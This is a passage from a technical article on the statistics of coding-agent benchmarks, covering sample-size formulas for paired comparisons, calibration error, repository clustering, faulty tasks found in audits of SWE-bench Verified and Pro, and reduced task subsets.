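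Among the studies' smallest task sets, the largest comes from a study that gives no intervals for its calibration scores. King and colleagues made firmer comparisons with a third as many tasks because they analyzed the tasks in pairs.

### A checklist for calibration claims

- **Start with the average gap.** Subtract the pass rate from mean confidence. The standard error of the gap is √((Brier score − gap²)/n), and a gap several times larger than that is solid even on a small set.
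- **Work out what perfect calibration would score.** Use the same number of tasks and bins. An ECE near that value is no evidence of miscalibration, and one well below it calls for an explanation.
- **For an AUROC, count the rarer outcome.** With 20 to 35 successes, expect an interval of about 0.12 to 0.15 on either side.
- **Look for a paired comparison.** If two methods judged the same patches, the interval should be for the difference between them, with whole tasks redrawn.
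- **After rescaling, ask which tasks supplied the fit.** Then compare the Brier score with p(1 − p), and check whether the new confidences vary at all.
- **Count the variants.** The best of 60 settings needs a fresh set of tasks before anyone relies on its score.
- **Do not compare ECEs across benchmarks with different pass rates.** In King and colleagues' tests, asking a model outright for its confidence gave an ECE of 0.18 to 0.20 where agents solved 73% of tasks, and 0.49 to 0.58 on office-software tasks where they solved 39%. An agent that is always confident looks better calibrated on easier work.

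## Choosing the number of tasks and repositories

Recommendations for the size of a coding evaluation range from about 120 tasks to more than 700,000, mostly because evaluators hope to detect gaps of different sizes. Calculating the number of tasks therefore has to start from the decision that depends on the result.

### From a decision to a number of tasks

Suppose a company is considering a new agent that costs $1 more per issue than its current one, and an issue the agent fails to fix costs about $20 of an engineer's time. The new agent pays for itself only if it fixes at least five more issues in every hundred. Five percentage points is therefore the smallest difference in fix rate that would change the decision.

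The company then estimates the share of discordant tasks, which produce all the noise in the gap. Here it expects 20%.

Choosing the number of tasks also requires choosing the statistical power, which is the probability of detecting a real gap of a given size. With the usual 80% power for a five-point gap, an evaluation would miss a real gap of that size one time in five. Raising the power to 90% takes about a third more tasks.

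With ψ for the discordant share and δ for the gap, the number of tasks for 80% power at the 5% significance level is

n = (1.96√ψ + 0.84√(ψ − δ²))²/δ².

A measured gap is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error between equally good agents is √(ψ/n). For the measured gap to exceed this threshold 80% of the time, the true gap must be another 0.84 standard errors above it. When the true gap is δ, the standard error is √((ψ − δ²)/n). Setting δ equal to 1.96√(ψ/n) + 0.84√((ψ − δ²)/n) and solving for n gives the formula.

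The company would need (1.96 × 0.447 + 0.84 × 0.444)²/0.05², or about 625 tasks. Detecting a ten-point gap would take about 155 tasks, and a three-point gap about 1,740. Because the two square roots are nearly equal, 8ψ/δ² is close enough for a first estimate.

With these 625 tasks, the company can distinguish a five-point gain from no gain. It can't show that the gain is at least five points, because the 95% interval extends about 3.5 points to either side. To show that the agent pays for itself, the company has to set δ to the distance between the true gain and the break-even gain of five points. If the true gain is eight points, that distance is three, and the company needs about 1,700 tasks.

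Kotawala checked a nearly identical formula on real data. For three pairs of models, he repeatedly sampled as many questions as the formula required, and the difference between the two models was significant in 80% to 83% of the samples. In his simulations with 500 items and a target power of 80%, the median power was 79% for the mid-p version of the McNemar test and 76% for the exact version.

### Estimating the discordant share

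The required number of tasks is almost proportional to the discordant share. Detecting a five-point gap takes about 310 tasks at 10% discordance and 1,250 at 40%. The discordant share can't be smaller than the gap, which sets a lower limit on the number of tasks. If the better agent solves everything the other does plus another 5% of tasks, 157 tasks are enough, according to *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026), a study of methods that make language models recheck their answers.

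The smallest gap that a fixed set can detect therefore depends on which agents the evaluator compares. With n tasks and a discordance of ψ, it is roughly 2.8√(ψ/n). On 500 tasks, that is 5.6 points at 20% discordance and 2.8 points at 5%. In *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), an audit of systems that answer questions about videos, a 3.0-point gain from one kind of change was more informative than a 3.5-point gain from another, because the first kind changed the result on far fewer questions.

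Earlier results on the same tasks give the best estimate of the discordant share, the fraction of tasks that only one of the two agents solves. Neighboring entries near the top of SWE-bench Verified disagree on about 12% of tasks. Without such results, an evaluator can use Wang's rule of thumb, which gives about 19% at a pass rate of 75%, a cautious estimate for agents as similar as those neighbors.

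The evaluator can also measure the share of discordant pairs partway through. Schepers, Brannath and colleagues (2026) work out the method for a trial of two treatments for childhood glaucoma in *Blinded sample size review for McNemar's test*. After a first batch, the researchers count the discordant pairs without looking at which treatment did better, then use the count to set the final sample size. The false-alarm rate stays at or below 5% because the number of discordant pairs carries no information about which one did better.

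In their simulations, with a true discordance of 20% and a 15-point gap, power was between 83% and 86% for first batches of 15 to 60 pairs. But a small first batch gave an unreliable estimate of the discordance and often led to an unnecessarily large trial. The average total was 96 pairs with a first batch of 15 and 79 with a first batch of 60, compared with 72 if the researchers had known the discordance from the start.

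When comparing coding agents, evaluators should draw the first batch of tasks at random from the whole pool, and their script should print only the number of tasks on which the agents' results differ. If evaluators see which agent is ahead and stop when the answer looks good, they lose the protection against false alarms.

The number of tasks the current agent fails also limits how much improvement a benchmark can show. If the agent solves 95 of 100 tasks, even a perfect successor can gain only five, one fewer than the exact test needs for significance. *Consistency Is Not Correction* reports this problem in one of its own experiments. The model had failed only 4 of 60 arithmetic problems, so no method of correcting its wrong answers could have produced a significant gain. An evaluator can check for this before running the new agent.

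### Planning with several runs per task

With K runs per agent, Miller's version of the formula separates the two kinds of noise:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (task variance of the gap + run variance of both agents/K)/δ².

The table applies it to a five-point gap. With one run, the total variance is 0.20 in both columns, which corresponds to about 20% discordance. Three-quarters of that variance comes from run-to-run noise in the middle column, as in the earlier pilot example, and from the tasks in the last column.

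| Runs per task | Tasks needed, mostly run-to-run noise | Tasks needed, mostly task-sampling noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 630 | 630 |
| 2 | 390 | 550 |
| 5 | 250 | 500 |
| 10 | 200 | 490 |
| Unlimited | 160 | 470 |

Running each task five times cuts the required number of tasks by 60% in one case and by 20% in the other. Even with the 60% cut, the number of attempts per agent rises from 630 to 1,250.

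Miller also calculates that detecting a three-point gap with no run-to-run noise takes 969 questions, and he suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. His calculation uses a task variance of 1/9. But he assumes that scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and have a correlation of 0.5 between models, which gives a variance of 1/12 and should reduce the number of questions to about 730.

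Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, tested whether a file of project instructions helps an agent, then used simulation to estimate how many tasks such a test needs. The study ran one agent on 15 tasks and the other on 17, with three runs per task under each condition. With 17 tasks, it would have detected a 30-point effect only 57% of the time. Detecting a ten-point effect would take about 120 to 200 tasks, a range that includes the 155 from the formula.

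In the simulation, going from three runs to ten raised the power to detect a 15-point effect from 13% to 58%. This result seems to contradict Khatri's conclusion that extra runs barely help.

### Why published requirements differ so much

The SWE-bench audit by Liu and colleagues gives three figures for the number of tasks needed to separate leading agents: about 900, 26,000 and 734,000. Each is correct under its own assumptions.

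The 26,000 figure is based on the current results of the leading adjacent pairs on Verified. The calculation holds constant each pair's share of discordant tasks and how those tasks split, then finds how many times larger the set must be for the gap to reach significance. The median is 52 times. For example, a pair with 54 discordant tasks split 28 to 26 needs 1.96² × 54/2² ≈ 52 times as many tasks.

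The figure of 900 tasks assumes a benchmark with better tasks. The two agents still disagree on 54 of every 500, but 60% of the disagreements now favor one agent. This widens the gap between their scores from 0.4 points to about 2.2, which takes far fewer tasks to detect. Liu and colleagues use this figure to argue that maintainers should look for tasks on which disagreements favor one side.

An evaluator needs 734,000 tasks per agent for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.2 points, or one task in 500, at a pass rate near 75%. This figure assumes that each agent attempts a different set of tasks, so the comparison loses the benefit of pairing. At the two smaller figures, the expected gap only just reaches the threshold of significance, and about half of evaluators would miss it.

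The last column of the table puts all three on the same basis. For the 0.2-point gap, it assumes the typical discordance of 12%.

| Published figure | Gap (points) | Same tasks for both agents | Power | Paired tasks needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 2.2 | Yes | About 50% | 1,800 |
| 26,000 | 0.4 | Yes | About 50% | 53,000 |
| 734,000 | 0.2 | No | 80% | 240,000 |

The size of the gap accounts for almost all of the remaining differences. Few buyers would choose one agent over another because of a 0.2-point gap, so the largest figure is irrelevant to most decisions.

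Bjarnason and colleagues recommend nine runs per agent to detect a two-point improvement on the 500 tasks in Verified. To detect the same improvement on similar tasks in general, the formula gives about 2,400 tasks, assuming 12% discordance and one run per agent on each task.

### The resolution ratio, and a shortcut that halves the answer

Kotawala proposes that benchmarks report a *resolution ratio*, q = n/n*, where n is the number of tasks in the set and n* is the number needed to detect the displayed gap with 80% power. A ratio below 1 means the set is too small to detect that gap reliably. For a five-point gap at 20% discordance, SWE-bench Verified has a ratio of 500/625 = 0.8.

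A gap can be statistically significant even when the ratio q is low. At a p-value of exactly 0.05, q is (1.96/2.80)² = 0.49. In one of Kotawala's examples, two models were 0.46 points apart on a test with 10,042 questions. The p-value was 0.049, but the test had only about half the questions needed to detect such a gap reliably.

He calculated the ratio for 40 comparisons among five models on four tests. It was below 1 for all seven comparisons with a gap of two points or less, and above 1 for all 23 with a gap of more than five points.

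When the gap comes from the results, q contains the same information as the p-value, as Kotawala acknowledges. The ratio is more useful for planning, when the gap is chosen in advance. *Consistency Is Not Correction* uses it this way and finds a ratio of 0.38 for a five-point gain on its 60-task sets.

Kotawala also describes a shortcut that can give about half the required number of tasks. An evaluator takes a sample size from a calculator for unpaired groups and multiplies it by 1 − r, where r is the correlation between the two agents' results. This is valid only if the calculator includes both agents' variance. For pass rates of 65% and 60% with a correlation of 0.30, the correct number is 1,028 tasks. A formula that includes only one agent's variance gives 736, and multiplying by 0.7 reduces that to 515.

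Kotawala reports that three of the five formulas and programs he tried led to the lower figure, though he does not know how many published evaluations contain the mistake. Readers can test any calculator with the same pass rates. For two unpaired groups, it should return about 1,470 tasks per agent.

Comparing many agents requires more tasks. Ten agents form 45 pairs, and a Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. This multiplies the required number of tasks by 2.14, so detecting a five-point gap at 20% discordance takes about 1,340 tasks.

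### Tasks from the same repository

These calculations assume that tasks are independent. But two issues from one repository share its code, tests and conventions, so an agent that solves one is somewhat more likely to solve the other. The second issue therefore adds less information than an issue from a new repository would.

The *design effect* measures the loss. With m tasks from each repository, the variance of the score is larger by a factor of

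1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where ρ is the share of the variance in results that lies between repositories. If ρ is 0, the tasks are independent. If ρ is 1, every repository is worth a single task. Dividing the number of tasks by the design effect gives the number of independent tasks they are worth.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the effect using the published results of 129 submissions to SWE-bench Verified. The median ρ was only 0.034. Qiu then drew many sets of 40 tasks. When the tasks were drawn at random from all 500, a submission's score had a standard deviation of 7.1 points. When 20 tasks came from each of two repositories, the standard deviation was 9.0 points. For a typical submission it rose by a factor of 1.25, so 40 tasks from two repositories measured the score about as precisely as 40/1.25² ≈ 26 tasks drawn at random.

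Taking five tasks from each of eight repositories gave a slightly smaller standard deviation than a random draw. Only ten repositories had at least five tasks, so every sample of this kind included eight of those ten.

Much of the repository effect comes from differences in task difficulty. After Qiu adjusted for how often other submissions solved each task, the median ρ fell to 0.012. Adjusting the scores for difficulty also reduced the standard deviation to about 5.5 points no matter how the tasks were drawn, a larger reduction than came from spreading them over more repositories.

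A small ρ can still matter when one repository supplies a large share of the tasks. *Pairing Matters* (2026), a comparison of 18 combinations of scaffold and model, reports that Django supplies 231 of the 500 tasks in Verified, sympy supplies 75, and Flask, the smallest contributor, supplies one.

When repositories differ in size, m is the average, over all tasks, of the number of tasks in each task's repository. For Verified, m is 129. The next table shows how many independent tasks different sets would be equivalent to for a claim about Python repositories in general, if ρ is 0.034.

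| Set | Tasks | Repositories | Design effect | Worth in independent tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified as it is | 500 | 12 | 5.4 | 93 |
| The same number, spread evenly | 500 | 12 | 2.4 | 210 |
| Five tasks per repository | 500 | 100 | 1.1 | 440 |
| DeepSWE, spread as evenly as possible | 113 | 91 | 1.0 | 110 |

By this estimate, DeepSWE's 113 tasks support a claim about unfamiliar repositories at least as well as Verified's 500 do. The comparison is rough because the value of ρ comes from only 12 repositories and may differ for DeepSWE. It also varied across submissions to Verified, from about 0.007 to 0.073. At 0.012, Verified would be equivalent to about 200 tasks. A claim about further issues from the same 12 projects, in the same proportions, doesn't need this correction.

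Adding tasks from the same repositories eventually stops helping. With R repositories of equal size, the set can never give more precision than R/ρ independent tasks would, which is about 350 tasks for 12 repositories at a ρ of 0.034.

*Pairing Matters* selected 100 of the 500 tasks, including 33 from Django, where a proportional draw would have included 46. Based on the actual counts for all 12 repositories, the subset is equivalent to about 66 independent tasks, compared with 54 for a proportional draw. Including fewer Django tasks also changes what the average score measures, so comparing it with scores on the full benchmark would require reweighting the tasks.

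The problem is much worse when designers enlarge a benchmark by generating variants of the same task. Qiu tested this on GSM-Symbolic, which contains school mathematics problems built from templates and where ρ was 0.74. The score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points with 100 problems from 100 templates, and 9.2 points with ten variants of each of ten templates. Going from five variants per template to ten reduced the standard deviation by only about 2%.

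For a gap between two agents, ρ has to describe the task-by-task differences in their results, and Qiu did not estimate that ρ for SWE-bench. Shared difficulty largely cancels out in those differences, but one agent may still be better on a particular project. Kotawala found similar variation across the 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro. Most values of ρ were tiny, with a median of 0.001, but each subject has about 860 questions, so the median design effect was still 1.9. One pair of models was 6.6 points apart mainly because of a few subjects, and accounting for this raised the number of questions needed to compare them from 432 to 13,621.

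Standard errors that account for clustering usually use an estimate of ρ from the evaluation itself. Miller reports that these standard errors were three times as large as the ordinary ones on one reading test, where many questions share a passage. The method needs many clusters. When Qiu resampled whole repositories to compute 95% intervals, the intervals contained the true score only 53% of the time with two repositories and never with one.

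An evaluator with few repositories can estimate ρ from earlier submissions and multiply the width of the ordinary interval by √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). In Qiu's tests, this correction restored coverage to 94% or 95%, even with ρ estimated from only three submissions.

### Tasks needed to measure calibration

Expected calibration error (ECE) needs a separate sample-size calculation because it is biased upward. With ten equally filled bins and confidences near 0.5, a calibrated agent's measured ECE on n tasks averages 1.26/√n and exceeds 1.76/√n about one time in 20.

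Let d be the calibration error that would change the decision. The table gives the number of tasks at which the bias falls to d, and the number at which a calibrated agent's measured error exceeds d only one time in 20. The last column gives the number needed to detect a real error of size d in every bin with 80% power, using a chi-squared test that divides each bin's squared gap by its chance variance and adds up the results.

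| Error of interest, d | Average ECE of a calibrated agent falls to d | Calibrated agent exceeds d one time in 20 | Real error of d detected with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 160 | 310 | 410 |
| 0.05 | 640 | 1,240 | 1,620 |
| 0.03 | 1,770 | 3,430 | 4,510 |
| 0.02 | 3,980 | 7,720 | 10,150 |

The last figure for a two-point error agrees well with the simulations of Roelofs and colleagues.

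Using five bins instead of ten would halve the first of these requirements. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) gives the same rule for binned ECE, with a sample size proportional to the number of bins and to 1/d². The sample needed to detect a real error would fall by only about a fifth, because that test already allows for chance gaps. Wider bins could also hide part of the error.

Medical researchers face the same problem when they test a model that predicts a patient's risk. One rule of thumb is to include at least 100 patients who have the outcome and 100 who do not. *External validation of clinical prediction models* found that even 200 of each can give imprecise estimates, especially of calibration. A coding agent that solves 95% of tasks would have to attempt about 2,000 tasks to produce 100 failures.

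*Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* illustrates how unstable results from small samples can be, using a model that predicts which Covid-19 patients will deteriorate. The paper simulated 100 samples of 100 patients each. Even though it assumed the model was perfectly calibrated, the calibration curves varied widely from sample to sample.

*External validation of clinical prediction models* recommends choosing the sample size by simulation, which also works for coding agents. The evaluator first uses a pilot to estimate the confidences the agent is likely to state. A program then repeatedly simulates results for a calibrated agent and for one with the smallest calibration error that matters, and calculates the ECE of each. The evaluator increases the number of tasks until the two sets of ECE values rarely overlap. Unlike the table, this method does not assume that confidences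 lie near 0.5 or that every bin has the same error.

### Claims and the number of tasks they need

Unless noted otherwise, the final table assumes a 5% significance level, 80% power, one run per task and independent tasks. For a claim about other repositories, the evaluator should multiply the number of tasks by the design effect.

For the row on equivalence, two equally good agents need (1.96 + 1.28)²ψ/δ² tasks, with δ = 0.03.

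| Claim | Assumption | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| An agent's pass rate is within 5 points of its score | Pass rate near 50%, 95% interval | 385 |
| One agent beats another, true gap 10 points | 20% discordant | 155 |
| One agent beats another, true gap 5 points | 10% discordant | 310 |
| One agent beats another, true gap 5 points | 20% discordant | 625 |
| The same 5-point gap, with five runs per task | Mostly run-to-run noise | 250 |
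| One agent beats another, true gap 3 points | 20% discordant | 1,740 |
| Any 5-point gap among ten agents | 20% discordant, corrected for 45 pairs | 1,340 |
| Two agents are within 3 points of each other | 20% discordant, no true gap | 2,340 |
| An agent's average confidence is 10 points too high | Confidences near 0.5 | 200 |
| An agent's confidence is off by 10 points in every bin | Ten bins, confidences near 0.5 | 410 |
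| An agent's confidence is off by 5 points in every bin | Ten bins, confidences near 0.5 | 1,620 |

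## What larger sets cost and what they cannot fix

A larger set reduces chance error, but it costs more to run and leaves less time to check each task. Adding tasks with the same faults also does not remove the bias those faults cause. An evaluator can therefore have good reasons to keep a benchmark small.

### The case for a small set

Each added task makes it more expensive to evaluate agents. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) reports that HAL's evaluations cost roughly $40,000 across nine benchmarks, with one run per agent and at most two scaffolds per benchmark. On the 50 tasks of SWE-bench Verified Mini, the median agent cost $3.26 per task. At that price, one run costs about $2,000 on the 625 tasks needed to detect a five-point gap at 20% discordance, and about $5,300 on the 1,620 tasks needed to detect a five-point calibration error in every bin.

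Expert review is harder to scale up than computing. When OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, at least six experienced engineers reviewed each task it examined. At that rate, 100 tasks require at least 600 reviews, and 2,000 require at least 12,000. A small set is also easier to repair. *Pairing Matters* used 100 Verified tasks to stay within budget, removed those with grading defects, and drew replacements where necessary.

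Unpublished tasks are scarce too. To test what models had memorized from Verified, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three other models about every task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks, and Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's ID. OpenAI now favors tasks that experts write privately, and admits that this takes a lot of resources.

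These arguments are strongest when the evaluator is looking for a large difference. With a hundred sound, secret tasks, an evaluator can show that one agent is 15 points better than another, but can't tell whether a three-point gap is real.

### Hard problems that cannot be guessed

Another argument for small sets is that hard tasks are more informative. A model can guess half the answers correctly on a true-or-false test, but it is very unlikely to repair a large program by luck. In the extreme case, if a model solved an important open problem, that one success would be enough evidence of its ability.

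Wang accepts the extreme case but rejects the general argument. Solving an open problem is informative because almost everyone expected the model to fail. But most attempts at such problems do fail, and we learn almost nothing from an expected failure. If the model succeeds often, success is no longer surprising and the usual statistics apply.

In information theory, a task with even odds of success yields one bit of information, while a task with a 1% chance of success yields 0.08 bits on average. An evaluator would need about 12 of the harder tasks to learn as much as from one task with even odds.

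Ruling out guesses does not reduce the standard error either. Guessing affects what the score means, since 50% on a true-or-false test may reflect no ability.

Wang points out that job interviewers can learn a lot from a few hard problems because they see how the candidate reached the answer. A pass-or-fail grade reduces hours of an agent's work to a single bit. He argues that if benchmarks keep getting smaller and harder, they will need to produce more information per task.

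Gu, Rozière and colleagues (2024) deliberately chose a small set for an earlier benchmark, *CRUXEval*. They had about 1,700 short Python functions and could easily generate more, but they considered the speed and low cost of HumanEval's 164 problems an overlooked advantage, so they tested how far they could cut their own set. They repeatedly drew samples of different sizes and counted how often two models switched order. With 800 functions, the larger of two Code Llama models stayed reliably ahead of the smaller one, so they kept 800.

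With 800 tasks, task-sampling noise was about 1.5 points per model. Using all 1,700 functions would have reduced it to about 1.0. Cutting the set to 800 made sense given the gaps between models in early 2024, but the test doesn't show that 800 tasks can separate models one point apart.

### A narrow interval around the wrong value

The standard error describes only chance. If faulty tasks shift the expected score by a fixed amount, called the bias, the typical error of the score is

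√(bias² + standard error²).

Adding more tasks of the same kind reduces the second term but not the first.

Suppose an agent can correctly fix 80% of issues. One evaluator has 5,000 tasks, but a fifth of them have tests that reject every correct fix. Another has 200 tasks with sound tests.

| | 5,000 tasks, one in five faulty | 200 sound tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score | 64% | 80% |
| 95% interval around that score | 62.7% to 65.3% | 74.5% to 85.5% |
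| Typical distance from the true 80% | 16 points | 2.8 points |

The larger set of 5,000 tasks gives an interval one-quarter as wide as the smaller set's, but its estimate is more than 20 standard errors from the true value. An estimate from only seven sound tasks, with a standard error of 15 points, would typically be slightly closer.

Comparing two agents on the same tasks removes some of this bias, but only if the faults affect both agents equally. Suppose a second agent is equally good at fixing issues but has seen some of the solutions in training, so it passes a quarter of the faulty tasks. It scores 69% on average and appears to lead by five points. Most evaluators would find no significant difference with 200 tasks, but with 5,000 the false lead would be about six standard errors or more.

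Ndzomga argues that bias affects rankings less than absolute scores, because shifting or stretching the whole scale leaves the order unchanged. This is true of uniform distortion, but faulty tests can affect agents differently. *SWE-ABS* (2026) tested 30 agents on SWE-bench Verified with stronger tests. The Spearman correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.79, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. With UTBoost, an earlier set of added tests, it was 0.98. Some of the changes in rank may reflect small differences in score.

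### Two audits by OpenAI

In its February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI examined the 138 of 500 tasks that its o3 model failed to solve consistently in 64 runs, and found material problems in 59.4% of them. Faulty tasks are more likely to be in that group, so the figure does not apply to the whole benchmark.

The 59.4% amounts to 82 tasks, or 16% of the full benchmark. The 362 tasks that o3 solved consistently are probably not impossible, but some could also be faulty, with weak tests that accept wrong solutions.

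The audit found two main faults:

- **Tests that are too strict**, in 35.5% of the 138 tasks. In one task from the Python code checker pylint, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the issue never mentions. A correct repair that uses any other name fails.
- **Tests for unrequested work**, in 18.8%. A sympy pull request fixed three problems, but the task describes only one of them. Models often fixed that one and then failed the tests for the other two.

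The remaining 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

Anthropic reports a score of 95.0% for Claude Fable 5. If that covers all 500 tasks, the model failed only 25, so it passed at least 57 of the 82 flawed tasks, which OpenAI describes as extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or human. The model may have remembered the solutions or inferred the missing requirements, or some tasks may be less flawed than the reviewers judged. OpenAI saw remembered solutions in its own GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks the company had considered almost impossible. On one of them, the model's reasoning included details from the release notes of a later version of Django.

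The total score cannot show how much of this performance came from memory. Liu and colleagues cite a separate automated audit that found quality problems in more than a quarter of the tasks. Removing those tasks raised the average Verified score by 9.9% and changed the rankings.

In February, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. In July, it withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. The estimate covers the whole public set, because an automated filter checked every task. The filter flagged 286 tasks. Of these, investigator agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 broken, and human engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken. Any broken tasks that the filter missed would add to both counts.

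Some of Pro's faults raise scores instead of lowering them. In 9.4% of all tasks, weak tests were the fault the engineers chose most often, while the agents put the share at 4.1%. Because the faults can raise or lower scores, a reader can't correct a Pro score by adding a fixed number of points. *Veritas* (2026), a paper on generating graders for agent tasks, cites the release notes that Pro's maintainers issued in September for a second version.

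### Speed benchmarks and the ten tasks that dominate a score

Some benchmarks test whether agents can make working code faster. They compare the agent's patch with a reference patch from a human developer, so the score is fair only if the reference patch reliably speeds up the program.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, tested this on three benchmarks. They ran every reference patch three times on each of four types of Google Cloud machine, then checked whether the patch was faster than the original code and whether it still met the benchmark's rule for including a task. GSO, for example, normally requires a speedup of at least 1.2 times.

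| Benchmark | Tasks | Faster in all 12 replays | Met the benchmark's rule in all 12 | Median change in running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | 102 | 91 | 39 | −54% |
| SWE-Perf | 140 | 48 | 11 | −0.03% |
| SWE-fficiency | 498 | 470 | 411 | −56% |

Requiring a patch to meet the rule in all 12 replays is strict, since a patch that met it in 95% of independent replays would pass all 12 only 54% of the time. SWE-Perf's result is still poor, because most of its reference patches failed even the weaker test of being faster than the original code in every replay. Its timings varied less than those of the other two benchmarks, but its typical speedup was so small that even slight variation could hide it.

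SWE-fficiency has the most tasks and the most stable reference patches, but its scoring formula makes most of those tasks nearly irrelevant. For each task, it divides the agent's speedup by the reference speedup. It then combines the ratios rᵢ with a harmonic mean,

score = n / (sum over tasks of 1/rᵢ),

where any ratio below 0.001 counts as 0.001. A task on which the agent matches the reference adds 1 to the sum, and a task at the minimum adds 1,000. An agent that matched the reference on 497 tasks and fell to the minimum on one would therefore score 498/1,497, or 0.33, instead of 1.

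In the eight submissions that Chen and colleagues examined, the worst ten tasks carried 58.5% to 82.8% of the total weight, and a single task carried 33.6% for Claude Opus 4.5. Concentrated weights also increase task-sampling noise. Even if the ten worst tasks shared their weight equally, the standard error would be about 18% to 26% of the score. The scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5, 0.155 and 0.157, differ by much less than that.

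Chen and colleagues raised the minimum ratio to 0.5 so that one failure could not dominate the score. Six of the eight submissions changed rank, and 8 of the 28 pairs changed order. They do not claim that 0.5 is the right value, and a user who cares most about severe failures may prefer the original rule. But the 498 tasks may not all have much influence on the ranking.

### DeltaSelect and partial credit

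An evaluator who cannot run more tasks can try to learn more from each one. One way is to give partial credit, which separated models with similar pass rates in ExpertCrowd-SWE. Conn tested the value of partial credit while building DeltaSelect, his method for choosing a few tasks on which to compare two versions of the same agent.

The method uses 22,417 usable published attempts on DeepSWE, from 50 combinations of model and reasoning level with up to four runs per task. For each task, it

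1. draws one run from every combination with a complete set of four;
2. correlates the share of fail-to-pass tests passed in those runs with the combinations' full-benchmark scores;
3. repeats this 10,000 times and records the fifth percentile of the correlations.

A task ranks highly only if a single run nearly always tracks the full score. The median task's fifth percentile was 0.32. With partial credit, 22 of the 113 tasks reached 0.50, compared with 11 under pass-or-fail grading. But passing half the tests does not mean doing half the work, because tests overlap and differ in difficulty.

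For each task, DeltaSelect then fits a straight line that estimates the full score from the task's partial score, and it gives more weight to tasks with smaller errors around that line. It then goes down the ranking and takes every task that still fits the budget. With a budget of $0.65 per evaluation, it selected the tasks ranked 1 to 7 and 25.

Conn's largest reported saving is a factor of 27.1. He projects that distinguishing Claude Opus 5 from Gemini 3.6 Flash, which score 20.3 points apart on the full benchmark, would take nine tasks with one run each and cost $113.08. The published runs cost $3,063.63. Running nearly all the tasks once would have cost $740.58, so dropping the repeat runs reduces the cost by a factor of about four, and dropping tasks reduces it by a further factor of about 6.5.

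The figure is a projection from the same data used to select the tasks, and Conn did not run the nine-task test. His significance calculation leaves out task-sampling noise. The gap is also much larger than most developers expect from changing the instructions.

Published results were poor predictors of performance with a different scaffold. Conn used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to run GPT-5.6 Luna on the eight selected tasks and compared the results with estimates from DeepSWE's scaffold.

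| Reasoning level | Estimated score (%) | Score in Codex (%) | Estimated cost | Cost in Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | −0.5 | 20.4 | $0.13 | $0.32 |
| Medium | 19.4 | 45.5 | $0.38 | $1.34 |
| High | 53.3 | 56.3 | $2.04 | $3.00 |

The first estimate is negative because the fitted lines can extend below zero. Each Codex score comes from one run, and the high-reasoning run used a less controlled environment. Conn concludes that developers must measure their own baseline first.

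The eight tasks did give clear evidence about cost. Conn's revised instructions made the agent 58% cheaper overall and cheaper on every task. If neither version were cheaper in general, the probability of all eight differences pointing the same way would be 2 × (1/2)⁸, or 0.8%. But he tried ten configurations, and this p-value does not account for choosing among them.

Conn did not compare his selection of tasks with a random selection of equal cost. He warns that repeatedly developing an agent on eight tasks can tailor it to them, and that bad tasks affect the score more in a small set. With equal weights, one broken task in eight accounts for 12.5% of the score.

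### Other subsets and the claims they support

Ndzomga's selection rule is simpler. It keeps only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents solved, because tasks that about half of agents solve best separate agents of medium ability. This removed 44% to 70% of the tasks from seven benchmarks. The next table gives the average Spearman correlation between agent rankings on the subset and on the full set. CoreBench Hard asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers.

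| Benchmark | Tasks kept, approximately | Middle difficulty | Random, average | Random, worst draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 39 of 89 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 20 of 50 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| CoreBench Hard | 14 of 45 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.59 |

These correlations make the subsets look better than they are, because each subset's results also count towards the full-set ranking. If all agents were equally good and their scores differed only by luck, a random 39 of the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks would still have a correlation of about 0.65 with the full set. The comparisons also include agents of widely different ability, which are easy to rank.

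Absolute scores transferred less well. Predictions from a subset explained at best 90% of the variation in full scores, and this fell to 65% for agents whose scaffold had not been used to choose the tasks. Ndzomga therefore recommends reporting only rankings from a reduced set, running at least five to ten agents on the full benchmark first, and running the full benchmark again after a large jump in ability.

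More elaborate selection may not help with new agents. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) describes 80 tasks chosen from 350 to match the full set's scores, rankings and costs for 21 known systems. In Ndzomga's tests, a search that added the most predictive tasks one by one did worse on average than the difficulty filter. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) cites research in which simple random sampling remained a strong baseline, particularly for unseen systems. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), a 40-task subset kept 97% of pairs in the same order with 17% of the runs, but almost any balanced subset of that size preserved most of the ranking.

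A subset can therefore be used to roughly rank agents whose scores are far apart, or to quickly check for a large change between two versions of one agent, but it can't establish the order of agents with similar scores. A subset of middle-difficulty tasks is also unsuitable for estimating a pass rate or calibration, because it leaves out many of the tasks on which an agent's high confidence would be justified.

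### Collecting tasks automatically

Evaluators can now get far more tasks without writing them. *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) collects 32,079 tasks in 20 programming languages from 3,617 repositories. An agent worked out how to install each project and run its tests, and automatic checks removed unsuitable tasks.

| Stage | Pull requests left |
|---|---|
| All pull requests collected | 29,511,758 |
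| Include tests | 8,593,722 |
| Also linked to an issue | 805,598 |
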